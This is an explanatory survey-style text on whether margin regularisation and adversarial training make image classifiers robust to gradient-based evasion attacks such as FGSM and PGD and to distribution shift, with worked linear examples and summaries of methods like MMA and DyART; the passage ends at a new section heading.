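# Do margin regularisation and adversarial training make classifiers robust to gradient-based evasion and distribution shift?

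## What margins, evasion attacks and distribution shift are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs by the object in them, files into malicious and harmless, or reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and training adjusts their weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. These networks are often very accurate on new examples from the same source, but they do worse in two other situations. In an evasion attack, somebody deliberately makes a small change to an input so that the classifier errs. In distribution shift, the data differ from the training data because, for example, the weather, the camera or the decade has changed.

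Researchers often combine margin regularisation and adversarial training to make classifiers more robust. Margin regularisation adds a term to the training objective that is meant to push the classifier's decision boundary away from the examples. Adversarial training trains the classifier on inputs that an attack has already altered. Researchers disagree about how much each method contributes, partly because "margin" and "robust" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

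### Logits and the two margins

Given an input, a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. Converting logits to probabilities keeps their order. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. Changing an input so that it crosses this boundary changes the prediction.

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two quantities called margin. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The margin proper is a distance in input space, the size of the smallest change that brings a correctly classified input to the decision boundary. This size is measured with a norm. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest change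 to any single coordinate, and the l2 norm is its straight-line length.

A small example shows how the two can differ. A classifier has two numerical inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. Its score is the logit of A minus the logit of B, which equals 3x₁ − x₂, so the weights are (3, −1). The input (1, 1) belongs to class A and scores 2, so its logit margin is 2. The boundary is the line 3x₁ = x₂.

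If each coordinate can move by at most d, the most damaging move lowers x₁ by d and raises x₂ by d, which reduces the score by 3d + d = 4d. The score reaches zero at d = 2/4 = 0.5, at the point (0.5, 1.5), so the l-infinity margin is 0.5. In the l2 norm, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and its length is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 2/√10, or about 0.63.

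Multiplying both weights by 10 raises the score from 2 to 20 and increases the logit margin with it. The boundary is still the line 3x₁ = x₂, and the distances are still 20/40 = 0.5 and 20/31.6 = 0.63. Bigger weights alone can therefore satisfy a training objective that rewards only a larger logit margin, without making any input safer.

For a deep network the boundary is curved and no such formula gives the distance. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, call its exact computation intractable and fall back on an approximation: treat the network as linear near the input, with gradients in the place of weights. The estimated distance to the boundary between two classes is then

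|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two logits. The norm underneath is the partner ("dual") of the one that measures the distance: the sum of absolute values for l-infinity distance, as with the 4 above, and ordinary length for l2. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the same idea repeatedly. Their algorithm steps to the estimated boundary, makes a new linear estimate there, and continues until the label changes. The total change is an upper bound on the margin, because a nearer boundary point may exist that the procedure missed.

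In practice the two margins often agree on which inputs are fragile. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, estimated the input-space margins of 10,000 test images for a range of adversarially trained models and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by logit margin. For most models the rank correlation was strong, up to 0.86. It was weaker for two models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both came from methods designed to enlarge margins, including that of Xu and colleagues. The logit margin can therefore be a decent guide to which inputs are at risk within one model, but it is a poor basis for comparing two models.

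### What an attacker may do

Spammers were evading filters before deep learning, by obfuscating telltale words and padding messages with innocent ones. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) gave a general gradient-based procedure for evading non-linear classifiers and used it against detectors of malicious PDF files. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, altered images with a distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, because the classifier still got about half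 the digits right when random noise of size 1 made them hardly readable.

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

*Wild Patterns* (2017) distinguishes *error-generic* attacks, which succeed if the classifier predicts any wrong class, from *error-specific* attacks, which need a particular wrong class. The attacker's goal depends on the application. A malware author, for example, only wants malicious files to be classified as harmless.

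A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights. A black-box attacker does not, and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Biggio and colleagues also describe an intermediate attacker who knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, trains a substitute on similar data, and attacks the substitute. White-box testing is the most common, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), because it allows the strongest attacks. Another argument for it, which Carlini and colleagues take from security engineering, is that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

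For images, an attacker's capability is usually expressed as a single number, epsilon. Under an l-infinity threat model, the attacker can change each pixel by at most epsilon. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which is assumed to be too small to alter what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. They defend it as precise enough to test, and add that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. The model fits other kinds of data badly. For example, the author of a malicious PDF can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any, and the altered file must still carry out its attack.

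Success rates under different threat models are not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about robots, whose attackers may tamper with camera images, training data or communications. The same applies to two image classifiers tested at different values of epsilon.

### Two attacks that follow the gradient

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the true label, by following the loss's gradient with respect to the weights. An attacker can use the same machinery the other way round: hold the weights fixed, take the gradient with respect to the input, and raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in one step, which they call the fast gradient sign method:

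x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

1. Compute the loss L for input x and true label y, and its gradient with respect to every input coordinate.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry: plus where a higher value raises the loss, minus where a lower value does.
3. Move every coordinate by the full epsilon in that direction.

In the example above, the loss grows as the score falls, so the signs are (−, +). With epsilon at 0.4, the input (1, 1) becomes (0.6, 1.4), whose score is 0.4, and the classifier is still right. With epsilon at 0.6, it becomes (0.4, 1.6), whose score is −0.4, and the prediction changes. The score reaches zero when epsilon is 0.5, which is the l-infinity margin. For a linear classifier the attack is exact, meaning that no other change within epsilon raises the loss more.

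Goodfellow and colleagues also use the linear case to explain why imperceptible changes can change a classifier's output. If the average weight has magnitude m and there are n inputs, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, two inputs give a shift of 0.002, but 3,000 inputs, roughly the number in a CIFAR-10 image, give a shift of 3. A simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had 1.6% error before the attack and 99% after it, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

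In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones. Biggio and colleagues' algorithm already had its basic form, a gradient step followed by a return to the allowed region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the following version the standard one:

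xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

1. Start at a random point within epsilon of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back (the Π in the formula): reset any coordinate that has strayed more than epsilon from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
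5. Run the whole procedure again from other random starts. The attack succeeds if any run ends in a wrong label.

The random starts matter because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out isolated, much higher peaks. Their version of adversarial training trains the classifier on the examples this attack produces.

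### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack within a stated threat model. A successful attack proves that an input is unsafe, but an attack can also fail on an unsafe input, for example when the model's gradients are misleading (gradient masking). Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of inputs that are safe under that threat model. A weak attack makes this bound useless, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models with a fixed set of strong attacks called AutoAttack.

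With a perfect attack, robust accuracy would equal the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose margin exceeds epsilon. As a sanity check, Ngnawé and colleagues compared their estimates of these two quantities at an epsilon of 8/255. The estimates differed by 1.3 percentage points on average across their CIFAR-10 models.

A larger average margin does not guarantee higher robust accuracy. Suppose one classifier has margins of 0.01 and 0.09 on two inputs, and another has 0.04 on both. The first has the larger average, 0.05 against 0.04, but at an epsilon of 0.03 its robust accuracy is 50% and the second's is 100%. Enlarging margins raises robust accuracy at a given epsilon only if some of them go from below epsilon to above it.

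### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift needs no attacker. Three kinds recur in the literature, and they place rather different demands on a classifier.

*Corruptions* degrade an existing image. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each type had five levels of severity. They distinguish corruption robustness, which is average performance over disturbances chosen without regard to the classifier, from adversarial robustness, which is performance under the worst disturbance for that classifier within a small size limit. A network can do well on average and still fail in the worst case, as Szegedy and colleagues found with noisy digits.

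*New or restyled test sets* change the pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, although the models' ranking by accuracy stayed almost the same. Other test sets differ more from the original, with objects in unusual scenes or photographs redone in another visual style. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the images are unmodified and synthetic if existing images have been altered. Restyled images, corruptions and adversarial examples are all synthetic by this definition, which is one reason the word "robustness" causes confusion.

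*Drift over time* happens when the world changes after training. Recht and colleagues note that cars and mobile phones looked different a decade after the original photographs, so they chose new images from the same period as the originals to avoid this effect. In security, the drift is partly deliberate. Biggio and colleagues point out that the usual assumption of a stationary distribution fails for spam and malware because spammers and malware writers keep adapting to the detectors.

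Comparisons of accuracy on shifted data should also account for accuracy on ordinary data. Taori and colleagues give the example of two models, one that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but its lead shrinks from ten points to one. They therefore measure how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary data would predict, and call this effective robustness.

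### Accuracy under shift and robustness under shift

"Robust under distribution shift" can mean that a classifier labels foggy photographs correctly, or that it still does so after an attacker has altered them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured both in *OODRobustBench* on CIFAR-10, using four re-collected or otherwise varied test sets and the 15 corruptions. Two of their models show how much the results can differ. One was trained to handle corruptions, and the other was the adversarially trained model with the highest robust accuracy on ordinary test data.

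| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for corruptions | 96.56% | 83.54% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| Adversarially trained | 93.25% | 76.04% | 70.76% | 44.49% |

The corruption-trained model performs better on shifted data when there is no attack, but is almost useless under attack. The adversarially trained model is somewhat less accurate on shifted data but keeps much of its resistance to attack, which falls by about 26 points under shift. Li and colleagues distinguish a further case, the unseen attack, in which the data stay the same but the attack changes to one absent from training, such as one with a larger epsilon or a shift in colours.

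### The question and the main views

The question of whether margin regularisation and adversarial training make classifiers robust therefore has several parts, and people who agree on one may disagree on another. Xu and colleagues argue that robustness depends on the input-space margin and that training should enlarge it directly, since adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from some vulnerable examples and towards others. Others think that training on strong attacks already provides most of the robustness, and that margin terms add little or only appear to help when the test is weak. On distribution shift, optimists expect a classifier that resists the worst small change to cope with accidental changes too. Sceptics reply that fog or a new camera changes an image in ways no small epsilon covers, and that adversarial training, which lowers accuracy on clean data, may also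 lower it on shifted data.

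## The case for enlarging margins directly

Supporters of margin objectives argue that training should enlarge the margin directly, because the margin determines which small attacks on an input can work. Elsayed and colleagues applied this approach to deep networks in 2018, using their linear approximation. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) replaced the approximation with a search for the boundary, and Xu and colleagues later worked out how the boundary moves during training.

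Ding and colleagues object that ordinary adversarial training uses the same epsilon for every example. Some pictures are ambiguous and lie close to another class under any sensible classifier, while clear ones could tolerate much larger changes. They argue that a single epsilon is therefore probably wrong for many examples. If it is too small, the model stays fragile, and if it is too large, the model loses accuracy.

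### Linear classifiers, where the two remedies coincide

A two-class linear classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and predicts the class from its sign. For a label y of +1 or −1, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·s(x)), which is zero when the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Support vector machines (SVMs), the classic large-margin classifiers, use this loss.

Now let an attacker change every coordinate by at most ε.

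1. A change δ adds y·(w·δ) to y·s(x). This is a sum with one term, y·wᵢ·δᵢ, for each coordinate.
2. The attacker makes a term as low as possible by moving its coordinate the full ε in the harmful direction, which contributes −ε|wᵢ|.
3. Under the l-infinity norm the coordinates do not share a budget, so the attacker can do this everywhere at once. The total fall in y·s(x) is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.
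4. The hinge loss never falls when y·s(x) falls, so the same change also maximises the loss.

The result is an exact identity:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max(0, 1 − y·s(x + δ)) = max(0, 1 − y·s(x) + ε‖w‖₁)

The left side is the loss that adversarial training minimises if its attack is perfect. The right side contains only the clean example and a penalty on the weights. Both sides are the same function of the weights, so training on attacked inputs and regularising the margin are the same procedure here.

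The classifier from the previous section, with weights (3, −1), gives the input (1, 1) a score of 2. Its clean hinge loss is max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. With ε = 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the attacked loss is max(0, 1 − 2 + 1.2) = 0.2. The prediction survives the attack because the margin of 0.5 is larger than ε, but the attacked loss is still positive, so training on it continues to adjust the weights.

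The penalty also prevents training from lowering the loss of an unsafe classifier just by scaling up its weights. If training multiplies both weights by c, the attacked loss becomes max(0, 1 − c(2 − 4ε)). At ε = 0.3 this is max(0, 1 − 0.8c), which reaches zero at c = 1.25. Scaling is harmless here because the margin already exceeds ε. At ε = 0.6 the loss is 1 + 0.4c, so larger weights increase it. It can then fall below 1 only if the weights change direction and put the boundary more than 0.6 away.

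Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, note that equivalences of this kind hold for linear margin classifiers and for regression. An ordinary SVM adds its weight penalty outside the hinge loss, so the penalty applies regardless of the examples. Here the penalty is inside the hinge loss, so it no longer affects the loss on an example that is already far enough from the boundary.

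### Why deep networks break the equivalence

The derivation used weights that are the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient replaces those weights, and it changes with the input. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, point out that a network built from piecewise-linear units is exactly linear around each input, but with different weights in each region. Putting the gradient at x into the formula gives a penalty of ε‖∇s(x)‖₁, which is exact only while the attacker stays inside the region around x. Because this penalty uses the slope at the original input, it can give a different result from adversarial training, which measures the loss where the attack ends.

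The first-order margin estimate, the logit gap divided by the size of its gradient, has the same weakness. Suppose that moving a distance t in the most damaging direction leaves a logit gap of 1 − t − 2t². At t = 0 the gap is 1 and its slope has size 1, so the estimated margin is 1, but the gap reaches zero at t = 0.5.

Training on the estimate can even shrink the true margin. If an update changes the curve to 1 − 0.1t − 6t², the slope at the start falls to 0.1 and the estimate rises from 1 to 10, but the boundary is now at t = 0.4, closer than before. Xu and colleagues criticise the method of Elsayed and colleagues for this, and add that its gradient requires second derivatives of the network, which take a great deal of computation.

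Liu and Chan's experiments show why such estimates are appealing, but also hint at the problem. They start from the fact that simply making the logits larger can lower cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. With two classes and a logit margin of 2, the loss is 0.127, and multiplying the logits by 10 reduces it to about 0.000000002. To remove this shortcut, they penalise the squared gradient of every logit with respect to the input.

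On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, this penalty raised a small network's average estimated l2 margin on test images from 1.12 to 2.24. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 rose from 24% to 88%. On the training images, where the penalty acted directly, the estimated margin rose much further, from 1.11 to 4.41. One plausible reason is that training flattened the slope at those points more than it moved the boundary. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised the average estimated margin on test images only from 2.34 to 2.42, and PGD accuracy from 92.6% to 92.8%.

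### Lipschitz bounds

A more cautious approach limits how fast the logit gap can change. Let g(x) be the gap between the true class's logit and another class's. If L is a Lipschitz constant of g, then moving the input by a distance d changes g by at most L·d. An attacker who wants to bring g down to zero must therefore move at least g(x)/L. Taking the smallest such ratio over all the other classes gives

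margin ≥ min over k of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / L_k

where f_y is the true class's logit and L_k is the constant for the gap to class k. This is a guarantee, whereas the first-order figure is only an estimate. For a linear classifier, with the norms matched, the bound equals the margin.

The bound is conservative because L must limit the slope throughout the region the attacker can reach. On the curve 1 − t − 2t², the slope reaches 3 in magnitude at t = 0.5, so an L valid up to that distance guarantees a margin of only 1/3, while the true margin is 0.5. An L valid up to t = 1 must be at least 5, which reduces the guaranteed margin to 0.2. No finite L is valid for the whole curve, because the curve keeps getting steeper.

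One can bound a deep network's constant by multiplying the largest stretching factors of its layers, but the bound is usually far too large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no input is stretched by the full factor at every layer. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, instead add a penalty during training that keeps each layer's factor near 1. Ding and colleagues argue that a constraint applied only at the data points is too local to describe the neighbourhood around them, while one applied everywhere restricts the network so much that accuracy suffers.

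This difficulty remained in 2026, when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, called numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks "vacuous" and said that architectures with a small built-in Lipschitz constant L sacrifice clean accuracy. For standard networks, they used local estimates of L in a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack within the l2 limits tested, but the formal guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of those rejections.

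### What "smoothing the boundary" can mean

People often describe margin regularisation as smoothing the decision boundary, which can mean smaller gradients, lower curvature or greater distance from the examples. A classifier can have one of these properties without the others. Dividing the weights (3, −1) by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller but leaves the margin at 0.5. A linear classifier has no curvature, but its boundary can pass very close to an example. In the curve example above, the update reduced the gradient at the input, increased the curvature and brought the boundary closer.

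The properties are still related, because the boundary must be far from an input if the logit margin there is large and the margin's gradient is small and changes little nearby. Some methods target one of these conditions. Liu and Chan compare their penalty with input gradient regularisation, which shrinks the gradient of the loss, and they describe another method that makes the loss more nearly linear around each example. The methods of Ding and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues try to increase the distance itself, which requires finding the boundary.

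### MMA training

Ding and colleagues call their method Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training. Its objective treats correctly and wrongly classified examples differently:

minimise Σ over correct examples of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ over wrong examples of the ordinary loss

Here d(x) is the margin, d_max is a threshold and β balances the two parts. With d_max at 32/255, an example with a margin of 6/255 contributes 26/255, and one with a margin of 40/255 contributes nothing. Misclassified examples have no margin to enlarge, so the method first trains the network to classify them correctly.

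The obstacle is computing how d(x) depends on the weights, because the boundary moves whenever the weights change. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this problem because its set of allowed perturbations stays fixed.

Ding and colleagues' main theorem avoids the obstacle by showing that a suitably sized gradient step that lowers the loss at the shortest successful perturbation increases the margin. The loss here is the negated logit margin, so it is zero on the boundary. Lowering it at the nearest boundary point puts that point on the correct side, so the boundary must have moved outward there.

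The linear example shows this. For the input (1, 1), the nearest boundary point in the l-infinity norm is (0.5, 1.5). The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input, so a step of size 0.1 at the boundary point adds (0.05, 0.15) to the weights and gives (3.05, −0.85). The score at (0.5, 1.5) rises from 0 to 0.25. The score at (1, 1) is now 2.2 and the absolute weights add up to 3.9, so the margin grows from 0.5 to 2.2/3.9, or about 0.564.

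The theorem assumes that the shortest successful perturbation is unique. When the loss and the norm are smooth, Ding and colleagues prove that the gradient of the margin is proportional to the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input. For networks with piecewise-linear units, or for the l-infinity norm, they prove only that there is a direction in weight space that both lowers the loss at that input and enlarges the margin.

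Finding the shortest perturbation exactly is intractable, so they adapt PGD:

1. Run PGD on the example with the perturbation length that worked for it last time.
2. Keep the direction of the result and discard its length.
3. If the attacked input is still correctly classified, search outward along that direction. Otherwise search inward.
4. Halve the search interval ten times to locate the point where the loss crosses zero, and store its distance for the next round.
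5. If that distance is below d_max, include the boundary point in the training batch under the original label.

A shorter perturbation may exist in another direction, so the search can overestimate the margin. A second approximation lowers the estimate. The class with the highest competing logit can change abruptly, which made the gradients unstable, so Ding and colleagues replaced the maximum with a smooth version that is always at least as large. This puts the boundary they search for closer to the example than the real one. With ten classes, the smooth version can exceed the true maximum by up to log 9, or about 2.2.

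Training only on boundary points and misclassified examples made the loss so flat around each example that PGD became worse at finding perturbations, which harmed training. Adding the ordinary loss on clean examples corrected this by making the loss surface steeper again. The smaller gradients had evidently weakened the attack, which does not by itself make the classifier safer.

### What a fixed epsilon does to the margin

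Ding and colleagues used the same mathematics to describe how ordinary adversarial training affects a single example. If an update lowers the highest loss within epsilon of that example, with the logit margin again serving as the loss, the effect depends on how epsilon compares with the example's current margin.

| Epsilon | What the update enlarges | What can happen to the margin |
|---|---|---|
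| Equal to the margin | The margin itself | It does not shrink |
| Smaller than the margin | A lower bound on the margin | It may shrink, but stays above epsilon |
| Larger than the margin | An upper bound on the margin | It may shrink towards zero |

The last row matters most to critics of a fixed epsilon, because it concerns the examples that most need a larger margin. Suppose the logit margin after a move of length t is 1 − t, so the margin, measured as distance to the boundary, is 1. If training uses an epsilon of 2, the logit margin at the attacked point is −1. An update that changes the curve to (0.8 − t)/2.4 raises this to −0.5, which halves the attacked loss, but it also shrinks the distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.8.

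For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues show a weaker version of the result, that adversarial training approximately maximises a lower bound on the margin as long as epsilon does not exceed the distance to the smoothed boundary. They infer that a large epsilon should work better if it is increased gradually during training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained at 24/255 from the start reached 10.9% clean accuracy, about the same as guessing, while one whose epsilon grew from zero over 50 epochs reached 58.4%.

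They also tracked the l2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under MMA and under adversarial training with an epsilon of 2.5. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 under adversarial training and 20.4% under MMA. This fits the theory, but part of the difference may be ordinary training error at a large epsilon, because their definition gives a misclassified image a margin of zero. In later tests, Xu and colleagues measured MMA about nine points below adversarial training at 8/255, despite its larger margins on training images.

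### Boundaries that move towards vulnerable examples

Xu and colleagues measured how the boundary moves during adversarial training. They define its speed with respect to an example as the rate at which the example's margin grows, and derive a closed formula for it:

speed = ∇θφ(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖

Here φ is the logit margin, x̂ is the nearest boundary point, θ denotes the weights, and θ′ is the rate at which training changes them. The numerator is how quickly the update raises the logit margin at x̂. The denominator is how steeply the logit margin varies with the input there, measured in the dual norm. When it varies less steeply, the same rise in logit margin pushes the boundary further.

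In the linear example, the update (0.05, 0.15) raises the score at (0.5, 1.5) by 0.25, and the denominator is 4. The formula therefore gives a margin increase of 0.0625, close to the actual 0.064. The two differ slightly because the formula is exact only for an infinitely small step.

Xu and colleagues took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. One had trained only on clean images, and had 85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The other had also undergone some adversarial training, and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy under PGD. They applied one step of adversarial training at 8/255 to each network and computed the boundary's speed for the correctly classified images in the batch. Among images with margins under 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% on one network and 29.4% on the other, even though the step was training on those images.

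The finding supports the complaint about a fixed epsilon, since epsilon exceeds the margin for all these images. Batch training is probably also a cause, because each step follows the average gradient of a batch, and an update that helps most of the images can hurt some of them under any objective. The measurement does not separate the two causes. It also covers only the direction of movement at one moment, when the boundary was moving in the right direction, away from the image, for about 70% of the vulnerable images. When Xu and colleagues tracked full training runs, the share moving the wrong way declined over time but never reached zero.

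### DyART

Their remedy, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), uses the speed formula to compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. If h(R) is the cost of having a margin R, then

∇θ h(R) = h′(R) · ∇θφ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖

This formula covers the l-infinity norm, which Ding and colleagues' expression for the gradient does not. It also keeps the denominator, which MMA treats as a constant. Training then proceeds as follows:

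1. Train on clean images for about ten epochs, because only correctly classified images have margins.
2. For each such image, search for the nearest point on a softened boundary, and discard results that fail a check of whether they are really the nearest.
3. Compute the cost of the margin and its gradient from the formula.
4. Add the ordinary loss on clean images and update the weights.

The softened boundary saves computation. An exact search approximates the boundary with every other class separately, so the computation grows with the number of classes. Like Ding and colleagues, Xu and colleagues replace the highest competing logit with a smooth maximum, which requires only one approximation per step. They add a setting β that controls the error. On the soft boundary, the true logit margin lies between 0 and log(K − 1)/β for K classes, or at most 0.44 with ten classes and their choice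 of β = 5. The soft boundary is always at least as close to the example as the real one, so the soft margin is never larger than the true margin. Even with the softened boundary, a DyART step took 1,171 milliseconds in their timing, against 531 for adversarial training.

The cost function is meant to favour small margins:

h(R) = (1/α) · exp(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The cost function's slope is −exp(−αR), so it is steepest at R = 0. When a step cannot enlarge every margin, enlarging a small one reduces the total cost more than enlarging a large one by the same amount. Margins beyond r₀ do not contribute to the cost.

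The preference for small margins was weak on CIFAR-10, where Xu and colleagues set α to 3 and r₀ to 16/255. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the slope has size 1 at a margin of zero and 0.83 at r₀, so the most vulnerable image counts only about a fifth more than the safest one still included. Setting α to 0, which weights all margins below r₀ equally, gave a robust accuracy of 54.8% at 8/255, compared with 54.7% for α = 3. Favouring small margins therefore cannot explain DyART's lead of about 1.5 points over adversarial training at 8/255. Larger values of α helped at 2/255 and hurt at 16/255, as one would expect.

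DyART reduced the conflicting movement. On the network previously trained only on clean images, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the images with margins under 4/255, compared with 29.2% under adversarial training. Xu and colleagues do not show that this reduction caused the gain in robust accuracy.

### Raising the average or raising the smallest

Methods for enlarging margins differ in which margins they target. A hard-margin SVM, which requires every training example to be on the correct side of the boundary, maximises the smallest margin in the training set. MMA raises the average margin, with each margin capped at d_max. DyART also uses a sum over examples but gives more weight to small margins.

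Wu and Yu argue that ordinary training already maximises the smallest margin and that this is part of the problem. They rely on a theorem by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent on losses such as the logistic loss converges in direction to the hard-margin SVM when a straight boundary can separate the two classes. To see what happens to the other examples, they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The smallest margin kept rising towards the SVM's value. Most of the digits, however, moved closer to the boundary, and the average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error reached zero.

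Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in deeper networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they had to estimate the distances. The smallest margin is signed and is negative for a misclassified example, so if the network cannot fully separate the data, a rise may only mean that the worst error has become less severe. The average margin uses absolute distances, so an example far inside the wrong region increases it. They also say that the conflict is not inevitable, since one can construct symmetrical datasets without it.

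Their remedy subtracts the average margin from the training loss, counting only correctly classified examples and capping each margin so that outliers do not dominate. For linear classifiers with two classes, they prove that the resulting loss is Fisher consistent, meaning that with unlimited data its minimiser still makes the best possible predictions. The proof does not show that the classifier becomes robust.

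For deep networks, the case rests on experiments. Wu and Yu enlarge the margin in the network's last layer of features and use a layer penalty, which acts as a Lipschitz constraint, to keep distances there comparable to distances in the input. In a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the layer penalty alone raised the average estimated margin from 0.17 to 0.45, and adding the margin term raised it to 0.54, so most of the gain came from the penalty.

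Another of their results is hard to interpret. An ordinary convolutional network on MNIST had an average estimated margin of 1.01, yet kept 87.5% accuracy under a PGD attack of l2 size 2. If the attack had been perfect, at least 87.5% of the digits would have had margins above 2. Either the estimates were much too low or the attack failed on many digits with margins below 2.

Olfat and Aswani also advocate an average margin, but they average the signed score y·s(x) rather than a distance in input space. They prove a bound on clean error for new data that tightens as this average rises relative to the largest possible score. The theorem does not consider an attacker.

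The robustness proof for linear SVMs covers one constructed dataset. Half of the points lie far from the boundary, at (10, 0) for one class and (−10, 0) for the other. The rest lie nearer, at (1, 2) or (1, −2) for the first class, with the mirror images for the second. Suppose that, by chance, every nearby training point from the first class is at (1, 2). The standard SVM then tilts its boundary to keep these points 2.24 away in l2 distance, and it misclassifies all the unseen points at (1, −2). Adding the average-margin term turns the boundary towards vertical, which moves it farther from the distant points. The distance to (10, 0) rises from 4.47 to 9.84, the distance to (1, 2) falls to 1.34, and the points at (1, −2) are classified correctly with a margin of 0.63.

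The average-margin SVM therefore makes fewer errors than the standard one on clean data and under attacks smaller than 0.63. It makes more errors when the attack size is between 1.34 and 2.24, because these attacks are large enough to flip points that lie close to its boundary but farther from the standard SVM's. On this dataset, adversarial training with an epsilon below 2.24 does not improve on the standard SVM.

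The example shows that accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, but the gain in the proof comes entirely from the unlucky sample. The probability of that sample falls from one half with four training points to 1 in 1,024 with 40.

A high average margin can also come from a very inaccurate classifier. In Liu and Chan's MNIST comparison, the network with the highest average estimated margin on test images, 3.21, was trained with a loss that requires a larger gap between classes and with very heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It classified only 18% of clean digits correctly. Their adversarially trained network with more moderate weight decay averaged 2.34 and classified 98.7% correctly. The smallest margin is no better as the only target, because it depends on a single example, which may be ambiguous or mislabelled. This is one reason MMA and DyART use caps, which direct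 training towards the many examples whose margins are small enough to matter but not too small to improve.

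## The case that adversarial training does the main work

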